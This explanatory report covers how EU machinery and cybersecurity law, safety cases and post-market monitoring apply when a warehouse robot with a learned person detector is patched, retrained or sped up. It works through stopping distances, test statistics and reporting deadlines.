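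The maker is responsible for the patch and has to show that the safety functions are unaffected. It can compare the hash of the safety controller's installed software before and after the update. Unchanged source code is weaker evidence. Sjoerd van der Zwaan of Solid Sands, which sells tools for testing compilers, warns that a compiler's optimisations can alter a program's numerical behaviour or the order in which it runs. If the maker rebuilds the safety software with a newer compiler, it should retest that software even if the source code is unchanged.

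The maker should also test the connection between the two computers, because a patch that keeps the driving computer busy for longer could delay its messages to the safety controller and cause needless stops. After installation, each robot repeats its usual tests of the emergency stop, scanner and brakes.

The main legal doubt is how much a patch can change the robot before it no longer counts as a patch. If the maker fixes the flaw by routing the robot's data through a new internet service, the Commission's exception for changed data flows might apply. If it did, the maker would have to reassess the robot's cybersecurity even though the safety controller's software had not changed.

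### Case 2: a planned detector with a longer delay

Suppose the new person detector in release 8 recognises crouching people but takes 0.1 s longer. In the design described so far, the scanner triggers the protective stop without the detector, so the delay only makes the robot begin its early slowing 0.15 m later.

The delay matters more if the maker relies on the detector for the protective stop, for example to avoid needless stops. The separation distance then increases from 2.03 m to 2.34 m. With the 0.95 m of allowances, the robot needs 3.29 m, but its zone is 3 m long. The maker has to lengthen the zone to 3.3 m or reduce the top speed to 1.3 m/s.

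Blind corners also need a lower speed limit. Where shelves hide people until they are 1 m from the robot's path, the permitted speed falls from just under 0.7 m/s to 0.5 m/s, even without allowances. The maker must therefore ensure that each warehouse updates the speed limits on its map before using release 8.

The maker is responsible for this update, which is not a substantial modification if the maker planned it. The maker should measure the reaction time on the robot, with the processor under its heaviest load, and use the slowest results instead of the average. It also has to repeat the stopping tests and check the detector on people who are standing, walking or partly hidden, as well as crouching.

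The law is unclear on whether the original plan covers the longer delay and, if it doesn't, whether the update is substantial. If the plan promised a reaction time of at most 0.2 s, release 8 is outside it, and the maker can no longer rely on having foreseen the change. The update still may not be substantial, because lengthening the zone changes a setting and does not add a protective device. An authority that follows the wording of the recital might disagree.

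The other question is whether the detector needs a notified body at all. If Gowling WLG is right that the new categories cover any machine learning in a safety function, the notified body has to approve the new detector as a change to the certified design. If the categories cover only models that continue to learn in use, a frozen detector falls outside them. The Commission's draft chapter on AI safety functions could settle this, but IBF Solutions reports that the group drafting the chapter has not fully approved it. A cautious maker should ask the notified body before releasing the update.

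The duty to get a change certified concerns the approved type, so it is also uncertain whether the duty applies to robots that customers already own. In practice, a maker who wants to sell new robots with release 8 needs the approval anyway.

### Case 3: an integrator raises the top speed

Suppose the warehouse hires an integrator, a company that installs and adapts robots, to raise the robot's top speed from 1.5 to 2.0 m/s, a change the maker did not plan. The separation distance increases from 2.03 m to 2.80 m, or 3.75 m with the allowances, and the robot's kinetic energy rises from about 340 to 600 joules.

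Whether the increase in speed counts as a substantial change may depend on the scanner's range. If the existing scanner can monitor 3.75 m, the integrator only has to change a setting. If it reaches only 3.5 m, the integrator has to add another scanner and connect it to the safety controller. This fits the definition of a substantial change in machinery law, so the integrator can become a manufacturer, with duties it would not have if it had only changed the setting.

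Reduced stability can lead to the same result. In a bend with a radius of 1.5 m, the sideways acceleration rises from 1.5 to about 2.7 m/s². An unsecured box 0.4 m wide starts to tip in that bend if its centre of gravity is more than about 0.74 m above the deck, compared with 1.3 m before. If the integrator has to limit the speed in bends to keep the robot upright, the limit is probably an additional protective measure for stability, even though it is only software. If only the load could fall, this is less certain, because the definition refers to the stability of the machine.

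If the change is substantial, Article 18 of the European Union's regulation makes the integrator the manufacturer of the modified robot. The integrator must then carry out a new conformity assessment and declare on its sole responsibility that the robot complies. This would be a heavy burden, because the integrator would also be responsible for a person detector that it did not train and whose test results it may never have seen. When several machines form an assembly, the regulation limits the duty to the affected machine, but it does not similarly limit the duty to the affected part of a single robot. Consumers who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt.

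A stricter rule applies if the integrator is also the robot's distributor. Under Article 17, an importer or distributor becomes the manufacturer if it modifies a product in a way that might affect compliance, even if the change doesn't require adding a protective device. An integrator that buys robots and resells them set to the higher speed would almost certainly meet this test. If it changes the same setting on robots that the warehouse already owns, only Article 18 is likely to apply.

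If neither article applies, the robot has no new manufacturer, but workplace safety law still requires the warehouse to keep its equipment safe for workers. *Transformation of machinery* (2024), a guide from the Dutch technology industry association FME, covers the responsibilities of employers and owners as well as manufacturers, and stresses documenting the risk assessment. The warehouse should therefore require the integrator's written reasons for considering the change not substantial, along with the test results.

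The tests are the same whichever company is responsible. The integrator needs to measure the stopping distance at full load on the worst floor, adjust the scanner's zone, and test the robot in its tightest bend. It must also change the emergency stop's timer. Braking from 2.0 m/s at 2.5 m/s² takes 0.8 s, but the timer cuts the power after 0.7 s, when the robot is still moving at 0.25 m/s. The spring brakes would then engage before the controlled stop was complete.

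The maker remains responsible for the robot as delivered, but it will test later releases only up to 1.5 m/s, not the new limit of 2.0 m/s. Release 9 could restore the old limit or contain a detector that is too slow for the new one. The warehouse needs an agreement on which company will test each release at the higher speed, and should not install a release until that company has tested it.

The speed increase probably has no effect under the Cyber Resilience Act. OSADL (2026), an industrial open-source software association, considers that customising a standard product is typically not a modification under that law. The answer might change if the integrator had to disable the signature check to install its own software. Even then, according to Addleshaw Goddard, a third party that makes a substantial modification is responsible only for the modified part if the change does not affect the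 whole product's cybersecurity. The original manufacturer remains responsible for the rest. Machinery law would be fairer to integrators if it divided responsibility for a single machine similarly.

It is also uncertain how the new Regulation applies to robots sold before 20 January 2027. Its definition of substantial modification is not limited to machines sold under it, so an integrator who substantially modifies one of these robots in 2028 would probably have to make it comply with the new rules, including those on cybersecurity.

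### Patching quickly or reassessing first

Security specialists want to install patches quickly, because attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. Industry groups have therefore argued against treating routine fixes as new products. DIGITALEUROPE's *Developing guidelines for the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) asked that the rules not require extensive legal analysis for each update and that security updates alone not count as substantial modifications by default. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance* (2026) welcomed the final guidance partly because it makes routine fixes less likely to create disproportionate burdens. Both groups represent companies that would pay for new assessments, but unnecessary assessments would also leave customers exposed for longer.

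Safety specialists worry about the patch itself, because even a small change can have effects far from the edited code. IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, therefore requires an impact analysis before anyone modifies a safety-related system. Engineers work out which functions the change could affect and repeat the relevant tests.

Makers traditionally avoided this conflict by certifying the software and then changing it as little as possible. Van der Zwaan argues that security patches have made this approach increasingly impractical, and recommends running automated tests after every change. His company sells such tests, but the argument is sound for any robot connected to a network. Machinery law also requires makers to act immediately if they have reason to believe that a flaw makes their robots non-compliant, so waiting can be a breach.

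An invented example shows why installing a patch untested and delaying it for a full reassessment are both unattractive. Suppose there is a 0.2% chance of an attack each day without the patch, and an untested patch has a 3% chance of causing a dangerous fault. Two days of tests on the affected functions reduce the chance of a fault to 0.5%, and a six-week full reassessment reduces it to 0.2%.

| Choice | Chance of an attack before the patch | Chance of a dangerous fault | Approximate total |
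|---|---|---|---|
| Install at once | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Test for two days | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Reassess for six weeks | 8.1% | 0.2% | 8.3% |

Two days of targeted tests are best here, but different figures could change that. If attackers are already using the flaw, two days may be too long. During the tests, the warehouse can reduce the risk by disconnecting the robots from the internet while keeping the local network that the supervisor needs. It can also park the robots if the flaw could let someone disable the protective stop.

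The European cybersecurity agency ENISA also recommends some caution. According to IBF Solutions' *ENISA Technical Advisory on Secure Update Mechanisms*, the agency's draft advisory of May 2026 emphasises controlled update processes in industrial environments and secure ways to return to an earlier version.

Separating the safety software from the rest makes it easier to decide whether an update needs new approval. The example robot's safety controller has its own processor and program, and the maker can give it its own signed update package. If the controller treats every message from the driving computer as potentially wrong, the maker can test this once with false, late and missing messages. After that, a Wi-Fi patch needs only a short check of the connection between the two computers, and the maker can release it within hours or days. The planned standard EN 50742 has a similar priority.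 According to IBF Solutions, it aims to protect a machine's control functions, especially its safety functions, rather than set rules for general IT security.

Separation does not help when the flaw is in the safety controller. It also helps little when a robot's protective stop relies on a learned detector, because the detector needs a powerful computer whose operating system and many software libraries need frequent patches. The maker has to repeat safety tests whenever a patch affects that computer. Keeping the simple scanner in charge of the stop lets the maker patch the rest of the robot faster.

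## Building the safety case

When a maker decides that a Wi-Fi patch doesn't affect the example robot's protective stop, it is making a safety claim, and an inspector, a customer or a court may later ask for the reasons. A safety case sets out the reasons for considering the whole machine safe, with evidence for each. Regulators increasingly require one for self-driving cars, but not for warehouse robots.

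### Who requires a safety case

The broadest requirement is in the United Nations' new rules on automated driving systems, which do all the driving within stated conditions, such as on motorways in dry weather. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, says the drafts require manufacturers to show in a safety case that a system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An authority or a designated assessor reviews the safety case. Manufacturers also need a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and controlling risks. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft sets no numerical performance thresholds. One of its rules is simply that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Approval will therefore depend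 heavily on the quality of the manufacturer's argument.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were adopted in June 2026, but they are not yet in force. The UN's vehicle forum voted on two versions on 24 June. One, draft Regulation No. 185, falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's vehicle approvals. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives these members six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. More than a fifth of the 62 members, or at least 13, would have to object to stop it. This is unlikely, because the members who voted in June were unanimous, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

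The other version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, China and Canada. It binds manufacturers only where a country writes it into national law, which Sidley says the United States almost certainly won't do. The American road safety agency, NHTSA, is instead updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases among the possible chapters of that guidance, with comments open until 31 July 2027.

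Official guidance on how to interpret the UN rules is also unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as its possible adoption date. In September 2026, British officials listed requirements in the regulation without matching assessment rules, and assessment rules without matching requirements. The first manufacturers and authorities may therefore have to work out for themselves how much evidence is enough.

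The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles already require documentation demonstrating that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks. This documentation is close to a safety case, though it goes by another name.

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally by itself. The government must also publish safety principles that aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. The Act does not mention safety cases, but detailed regulations could require companies to submit one, as the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission recommended in 2022. The Act largely follows the commissions' proposals. The government has been aiming to have the whole system in force in the second half of 2027.

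California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for testing and operating driverless cars. In April 2025, it proposed that applicants for these permits submit a safety case. It has since revised the proposal, so applicants should check the current text.

Companies can also follow UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of that case. It lists common mistakes in reasoning and topics the case must address, but doesn't prescribe particular tests or set a pass mark. A company that complies may therefore still have to persuade a regulator that the remaining risk is acceptable.

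### Why a machinery file is different

EU machinery law requires the maker of the example robot to have a risk assessment and technical documentation. In the risk assessment, the maker takes each hazard in turn, such as a foot under the lifting deck, estimates how severe the injury could be and how likely it is, chooses protective measures and records the remaining risk. The technical documentation adds drawings, test reports and a list of the legal requirements and standards that apply.

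A safety case starts with a claim about the whole machine, and its author has to explain why all the safety measures together make that claim true. Machinery law usually does not need this explanation because harmonised standards provide it. For example, a committee has already worked out how far a guard must be from a blade to keep fingers out, so a maker who follows the standard does not have to justify that distance again.

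This approach stops working when no standard covers the component, which is likely for the learned person detector. The maker then has to make its own argument that its tests are sufficient. It need not write a safety case for the entire robot, but a short one for the detector and the protective stop would fill the most important gap in the file. It would also help a notified body, if the law requires one. If the law doesn't, an authority may see the file only if it asks for it, whereas a vehicle authority reviews the safety case before approving a car.

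### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the robot stops before it reaches a person". Evidence is something people can inspect, such as a test report or a calculation. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Most claims are too broad to test directly, so the person writing the safety case divides them into smaller ones until each has its own evidence.

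The claim about stopping first needs conditions. Suppose it covers people who walk at up to 1.6 m/s and a robot that travels at up to 1.5 m/s with no more than its permitted load, on floors like those in the tests. The claim then depends on five smaller ones:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The scanner detects a person anywhere in its 3 m zone | Scanner certificate; tests with a leg-sized target in dark cloth at the zone's edges |
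| The robot starts to brake within 0.2 s and slows at 2.5 m/s² or more | Stopping tests at full load on the worst floor |
| A 3 m zone is long enough | Calculation of the required distance, 2.98 m |
| Where shelves hide people, the robot is already moving slowly enough | Check of the map's speed limits; tests at blind corners |
| The stop works even if the driving software fails | Failure-rate calculation; tests in which engineers crash the driving computer |

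The first three claims cover a person who approaches in the open. The fourth covers someone who appears from behind a shelf when the robot is less than 3 m away. Without the fifth, the others would hold only while the robot's software was working.

Writing out the argument reveals a weakness that could be missed in the separate documents. The zone is only 2 cm longer than necessary. If deceleration falls below about 2.47 m/s², the required distance exceeds 3 m, so a 2% loss of braking force makes the main claim false. A stopping test result of "2.5 m/s², within 5%" might look fine in a technical file, but it does not support this claim. Lowering the top speed to 1.4 m/s would let the brakes lose about a tenth of their force before the zone became too short.

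The conditions cover only people who walk, so the maker must lengthen the zone, lower the speed or give the warehouse a reason to believe that nobody will run there.

Authors often draw such arguments as diagrams. The most common method, Goal Structuring Notation, shows how the main goal divides into smaller goals and which evidence supports them. This helps reviewers notice a claim with no evidence. However, as *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) explains, the notation structures an argument but offers little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough. The brake report above could appear in such a diagram with no sign of its weakness.

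*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that applied these methods to drones inspecting underground mines, where there is no satellite positioning and a collision could cause a fire or explosion. The team concentrated on showing that a drone that loses its signal can retrace its path and land safely. This made the work more manageable, because the team did not have to show that the signal never fails. The scanner similarly reduces what the example robot's maker has to show.

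Some new driving systems are hard to divide in this way because they use a single AI model for everything from interpreting camera images to choosing a manoeuvre. A safety case for such a system cannot include test results for a separate person detector. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan has proposed that the UN group examine whether these systems need their own requirements, because outsiders have little insight into how they reach decisions.

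### The evidence for a learned detector

The claims about the example robot don't depend on the person detector, because the scanner triggers the protective stop. If the maker wants the detector to trigger it instead, so that the robot no longer stops for trailing plastic wrap, the safety case has to show that the detector, a trained model, finds people reliably.

Researchers at the University of York published a method for building safety cases in 2021, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). They wrote it mainly for models that engineers train on labelled examples before release. Each of its six stages produces evidence and part of the safety argument.

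**Scoping** establishes what the detector must do for the robot. The evidence is a description of the detector's task, the warehouse and the other safeguards, and a requirement from the risk assessment of the whole robot, such as reporting every person in the robot's path before they are 3 m away. AMLAS starts from this requirement, so if the risk assessment overlooked people on ladders, the later stages may not reveal the omission.

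**Safety requirements** turn that task into something engineers can measure. Suppose the detector processes ten images a second. A person and a robot approaching each other at 3.1 m/s close the gap from 4 m to 3 m in about 0.3 s, so the detector gets three images. The maker should limit misses per encounter rather than per image, for example to one in 1,000, because misses are rarely random. A detector that missed 5% of images at random would miss all three only once in 8,000 encounters, but one that cannot recognise a crouching person will probably fail on all three. The maker should therefore also apply the limit to crouching people separately. The evidence from this stage is the list of requirements and the reasons for each number.

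**Data management** provides evidence that the examples suit the task. The AMLAS criteria are relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Four postures, five distances, three light levels and three degrees of concealment give 180 combinations, and the maker can count the examples of each. A second person can check a sample of the labels. The maker also has to keep the data for training, internal testing and final verification separate. It should split them by warehouse, because two images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, and a model trained on one will do well on the other.

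During **model learning**, engineers record which models they tried, why they chose one and how it performed in internal tests. The test results are weak evidence of safety because the engineers saw them while adjusting the model. The record is still useful to a reviewer because it might show, for instance, that the engineers let the model miss more people in exchange for fewer needless stops.

**Model verification** provides the strongest evidence about the detector alone. Testers who did not train the detector run it on data its developers have never seen. If it detects the person in each of 300 independent encounters with crouching people, the maker can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 100. The target of one in 1,000 requires 3,000 such encounters without a miss, or about 4,700 with one miss.

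**Model deployment** covers the detector on the actual robot, with a dusty lens, a hot processor and vibration from the wheels. The evidence includes tests of the complete robot and a log of the detector's errors. It should also show how the robot behaves in conditions that the training data didn't cover. If the warehouse lights fail, for example, the robot might slow to walking pace or less and rely on the scanner.

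AMLAS makes it harder to forget a kind of evidence, but it does not determine how many people the robot can acceptably fail to detect. The acceptable number depends on how often people enter the robot's path and what else protects them.

### What testing can prove

A long test without failures does not show that a machine never fails. If dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, the maker must test for long enough to reduce that chance to 5%:

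e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

This gives three million hours for a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours, the least strict end of performance level d. The fleet of 500 robots, each running 6,000 hours a year, accumulates those hours in one year. The strict end of level d requires a rate ten times lower, which would take ten years. If one failure occurs during the test, the required total rises to about 4.7 million hours, and with two failures it rises to 6.3 million.

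A maker cannot do this much testing before selling the robot, because ten test robots running day and night would need about 34 years. Cars have the same problem. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND, shows that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than American drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving continuously at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

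An hour of operation in an empty aisle provides no evidence about whether the robot detects people. If someone steps into a robot's path once every ten hours on average, three million hours include only about 300,000 such encounters. People also have to notice and report failures, and a picker who jumps aside may never mention that the robot did not brake.

The formula also assumes that the robot stays the same. If the maker releases a new detector every two months, the fleet runs each version for only 500,000 hours. Even with no failures, those hours support only a claim that the failure rate is below six per million hours, six times the target. A maker that improves its detector often may therefore never have strong statistical evidence for the version in use.

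Dividing the claim can reduce testing. Suppose the scanner misses one person in 10,000 and the detector one in 1,000, and either can stop the robot. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in ten million encounters. Testing that figure directly would take 30 million encounters, but the maker can test the scanner with 30,000 and the detector with 3,000.

The maker then has to show that the scanner and the detector miss people independently, which is difficult. Someone lying on the floor may be below the scanner's beam and in a posture that the detector rarely saw in training. If the detector misses even one in ten of the people the scanner misses, both fail once in 100,000 encounters, 100 times as often as if their misses were independent. The maker has to look for such shared causes through analysis and deliberate tests, because ordinary driving would take too long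 to reveal them.

Simulation can provide many more encounters, but they are useful only if the simulation resembles reality. The draft UN rules require manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are credible, according to Sidley. Farrell and colleagues describe a project in which engineers tested a robotic arm for catching space debris, both in simulation and on a physical test rig. The limits of the physical hardware caused problems for some requirements that had appeared to be met in simulation.

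### Which evidence survives an update

An update does not invalidate a whole safety case. The maker has to go through the evidence and decide which items still describe the robot. For three changes to the example robot, the result might be:

| Evidence | Wi-Fi patch | Retrained detector | Top speed raised to 2.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping tests | Keep | Keep | Repeat |
| Distance calculation | Keep | Redo if the stop takes longer | Redo |
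| Scanner tests | Keep | Keep | Repeat at the longer range |
| Detector verification | Keep if its timing is unchanged | Repeat | Repeat at the longer range |
| Failure-free hours in the fleet | Keep for the stop | Start again for the detector | Start again for the stop |

Each decision to keep an old test result after an update needs an argument that the update cannot affect that result. To keep the stopping test results after a Wi-Fi patch, the maker can cite the unchanged hash of the safety controller's software and earlier tests of the controller with faulty messages from the driving computer. If those earlier tests never included a late message, the argument is incomplete.

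The old detector's test results do not automatically apply to a retrained version, because retraining may change its response to any image. Engineers can still use the old version as a reference by running both on the same recordings. The new detector's miss rate is at most the old one's plus the rate at which the new version misses people the old version found. If no such new miss occurs in 30,000 independent encounters, the maker can claim with 95% confidence that new misses occur in fewer than one encounter in 10,000. If earlier evidence supports the same limit for the old detector with the same confidence, the maker can claim that the new one misses fewer than two in 10,000. This combined claim has at least 90% confidence, because each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

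This comparison is much quicker than another year of driving, but it works only for situations in the recordings. A new detector can also change where the robot drives and how close it gets to people, which old recordings cannot show.

Verification data also lose value with reuse. If the maker tests ten candidate detectors on the same 3,000 encounters and releases the best, it has chosen that detector partly because it happened to do well on those encounters. After several releases, the data have influenced the design even though they were meant to be kept out of training. The maker should regularly replace some of the encounters and limit how often its developers see the results.

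### Do safety cases encourage wishful thinking?

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The defence company BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod fleet between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have revealed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared the Nimrod case had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been in service for 30 years. BAE Systems presented its work as complete with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified.

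Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, considers this kind of failure a weakness of the method. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She recommends that engineers try to show how the system could be unsafe. She also notes that little research has tested whether safety cases make systems safer.

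Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, but to rename them "risk cases", make them shorter and closely involve the people who operate the equipment in writing them. Defenders can also reply that under EU machinery law the maker writes the technical file, with the same motive to find its own product safe. A safety case at least states the reasoning, so critics can challenge it.

Another reply is to make criticism part of the method. In Assurance 2.0, an approach developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, authors record "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and either resolve each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. For the example robot, a defeater of the first claim is that a scanner beam 20 cm above the floor passes over the arm of someone who has fallen. The maker might add a second scanner or a bumper that stops the robot on light contact. If it does neither,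 the reader can see that people lying on the floor have less protection.

Leveson's objection is strongest when the author writes the case after the design is finished, as has often happened. By then, every serious fault the author finds delays the sale. A maker can reduce this pressure by starting the case during design and paying people outside the project to look for flaws in it. The maker would probably learn more from two engineers spending a week trying to make the robot hit a dummy than from another week of normal driving. Regulators can help by asking which defeaters the maker found and what it changed as a result, since an author who found none probably did not look hard.

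Legal penalties help less. Great Britain's 2024 Act makes it a crime for a company to give the authorities false safety information about a self-driving vehicle or to withhold relevant information. This deters lying, but the assumption in the Nimrod safety case that the aircraft was safe anyway came mainly from a failure to check.

### Safety cases that change with the machine

A safety case that was sound at approval can be wrong a year later, after the brakes have worn and the warehouse shelves have been moved. In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases", which connect claims to data from the machine in use so that engineers learn when a claim may no longer be true. In the example robot, each protective stop could yield a new measurement of deceleration. If it approaches 2.47 m/s², the maker knows which claim may soon be false and can lower the speed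 limit or replace the brakes.

Car developers have taken up parts of this idea. *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, published by the robotaxi company Waymo in 2023, describes safety as something the company must keep re-establishing as its service and software change. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) proposes a requirements-based life cycle for an automated vehicle's safety argument. Such work explains how companies could maintain a safety case, but it does not show that vehicles with regularly revised cases have fewer accidents.

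Two proposals from Wybe Labs, a Norwegian-American company, deal specifically with robots. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026) separates three questions: whether the AI model responds safely in tests, whether the complete robot is capable enough, and whether this robot may do this task at this site. Approval on the third question covers one robot, one kind of task and one site. It also limits the robot's autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 5, to level 4 if its model is frozen and level 3 if it learns on site.

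Eide and Holt suggest that before a robot works with some independence in an institution such as a care home, it should complete at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 human interventions per 100 hours, or one in 400 hours. They present these figures as unvalidated proposals. Even if a robot needs only one intervention in 400 hours, its true rate could still be as high as 1.2 per 100 hours at 95% confidence, almost five times the limit. The threshold may help identify robots that are clearly not ready, but it cannot establish that serious accidents are rare.

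The sequel is about what happens after approval. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, define a certified region B, which contains all the states in which the approval is valid, and measure how far the robot's current state S(t) is from it:

Δ(t) = d(S(t), B)

The distance is zero while the robot is inside the region. If the example robot's certified deceleration is at least 2.47 m/s² and a worn brake achieves only 2.30 m/s², the distance on that measure is 0.17 m/s². If the distance exceeds an agreed tolerance, the robot would automatically lose some permissions, such as permission to travel at full speed, but a person would have to approve any extension. The stated reason is that an unnecessary restriction loses some work, while an unjustified extension may injure someone.

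A change in the surroundings requires a different response. If the warehouse starts a night shift with dim lighting, the robot may be working as before, but the tests in bright light no longer apply. A maker that looked only for faults in the robot could miss this problem. Eide and Holt would repeat the certification for the new conditions or revise the conditions of the approval.

ARC-2 also separates withdrawing a permission from stopping the machine. If a robot's approval lapses while it is lifting a patient, it should first slow down, bring the patient to a supported position and ask a qualified person to take over. An immediate stop remains available for emergencies such as a collision.

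Nobody has shown that ARC-2 works in practice. Eide and Holt report no trials on robots or even in simulation, no false-alarm rates and no tested thresholds. They also leave open how to combine measurements of different changes, such as weaker brakes and dimmer light, into a meaningful distance. They see ARC-2 as a complement to dynamic safety cases, which could use its measurements as evidence. The example robot's maker could use the measurements this way now, by setting a separate limit for each claim and leaving out the combined score.

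The proposal does not settle whether the mechanism that withdraws permissions is itself a safety function. Under machinery law, it probably is if it lowers the robot's speed limit when the brakes weaken and its failure to do so would endanger people. The maker would then have to design the mechanism to a suitable performance level, protect its software and include it in the safety case.

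## Monitoring machines in use and correcting faults

After selling a machine, a maker can keep its safety case up to date only if it learns about worn brakes, failures to detect people, and attacks on the machine. EU law requires some records and reports for this purpose but leaves large gaps. The United States requires crash reports for automated cars but has no equivalent requirement for warehouse robots.

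### The one-year record of safety decisions

Under section 1.2.1 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation, machines with self-evolving behaviour must record data on the "safety related decision-making process" of their software-based safety systems. They must keep the data for one year after collecting it. After an accident, investigators can use the separate five-year version log to see which person detector the example robot was running, and the decision record should show what that detector reported in the seconds beforehand.

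The Regulation does not specify how detailed the record must be. Suppose the detector triggers the protective stop and processes ten images a second. In a year of 6,000 operating hours, it makes 216 million decisions. At 100 bytes each, these take up about 22 GB, which fits on a cheap memory card. Video from one camera at 2 megabits per second would take up 5.4 TB per robot over the same period and show the pickers all day, which raises data protection problems. A sensible maker would therefore store every decision but keep images only from unusual moments.

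The maker has to choose carefully when the robot saves images. When the detector misses a person, it records that nobody is there, just as it does in an empty aisle. The robot could save images whenever the scanner triggers a stop but the detector has reported nobody. Some will show plastic wrap, and the rest will show people the detector missed.

Like the version log, this record is only for authorities, so a maker who wants to improve the detector should keep a second record. It is uncertain whether a frozen detector counts as self-evolving, but recording its decisions takes little effort.

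### What the maker has to report

The Machinery Regulation requires makers to report dangerous robots that do not comply, but not accidents in general. If a compliant robot breaks someone's foot, the maker need not report the injury under this law, although national law may require the employer to report it. Makers must also test samples of machines already on the market when the risks justify it, and keep a register of complaints "if necessary".

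The rules should become stricter by August 2028, when machinery law must reflect Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act. Under those articles, the provider of a high-risk system must follow a monitoring plan and report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 days if someone has died. The European Union's July 2026 regulation requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

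The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. They cover vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. TechTarget notes that they exclude routine bugs and vulnerabilities patched before anyone exploits them. The deadlines are in ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). Suppose the example robot's maker learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that attackers are using a flaw in the robot's Wi-Fi software:

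- By 9 a.m. on Tuesday, it must send an early warning.
- By 9 a.m. on Thursday, it must send general information and an initial assessment.
- Within 14 days of a patch or other corrective measure becoming available, it must send a final report.

For a severe incident, such as malicious code on the maker's update server, the first two deadlines are the same. The final report is due within a month of the second notification.

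The maker files its reports on a platform run by ENISA. They go to the national cybersecurity team where the maker is based. That team passes them on to its counterparts wherever the product is available, though it may delay this in exceptional circumstances. The maker must also inform affected users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*.

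These reports cover only security problems. If the detector misses a picker and no attacker or security flaw is involved, the Act requires no report, however serious the injury.

### Crash reports in the United States

The American road safety agency, NHTSA, requires named companies to report crashes on public roads if an automated driving system was active at the time or in the 30 seconds before. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current rules. A company must report within five days if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, was hit. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the deadline for most of these crashes was one day until June 2025.

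Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated vehicle struck something. Driver-assistance systems, which need constant human supervision, are subject only to the five-day rule, and for them a tow alone does not trigger a report.

A company must report even an alleged crash without waiting to verify the facts. NHTSA expects about 5,400 crashes a year involving automated driving systems and 3,700 involving driver assistance.

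The reports do not include the distance each fleet has driven. A company with 50 crashes in ten million miles has half the crash rate of one with ten crashes in one million, but it looks worse because it reports five times as many crashes. NHTSA describes the scheme as an early warning of defects and says it was not designed for comparing companies. It also declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for industry.

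### Releasing an update in stages

A maker can limit the harm from a faulty update by installing it on a few robots first. Suppose release 8 makes a robot brake late once in 10,000 hours of operation on average. The maker installs it on 20 robots and runs each for 72 hours, or 1,440 hours in total. If the fault occurs at random, the chance of seeing it at least once is:

1 − e^(−1,440 / 10,000) = 1 − e^(−0.144) ≈ 13%

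A 95% chance requires about 30,000 hours. Twenty robots that each run about 16 hours a day would need three months.

The next table shows the chance that the maker will have seen a fault by the end of each stage if it then extends the release to 100 robots and finally to all 500, for 72 operating hours each time.

| Robots in the stage | Total hours so far | Fault once in 1,000 hours | Fault once in 10,000 hours | Fault once in 1,000,000 hours |
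|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,440 | 76% | 13% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 8,640 | Over 99.9% | 58% | 0.9% |
| 500 | 44,640 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 4% |

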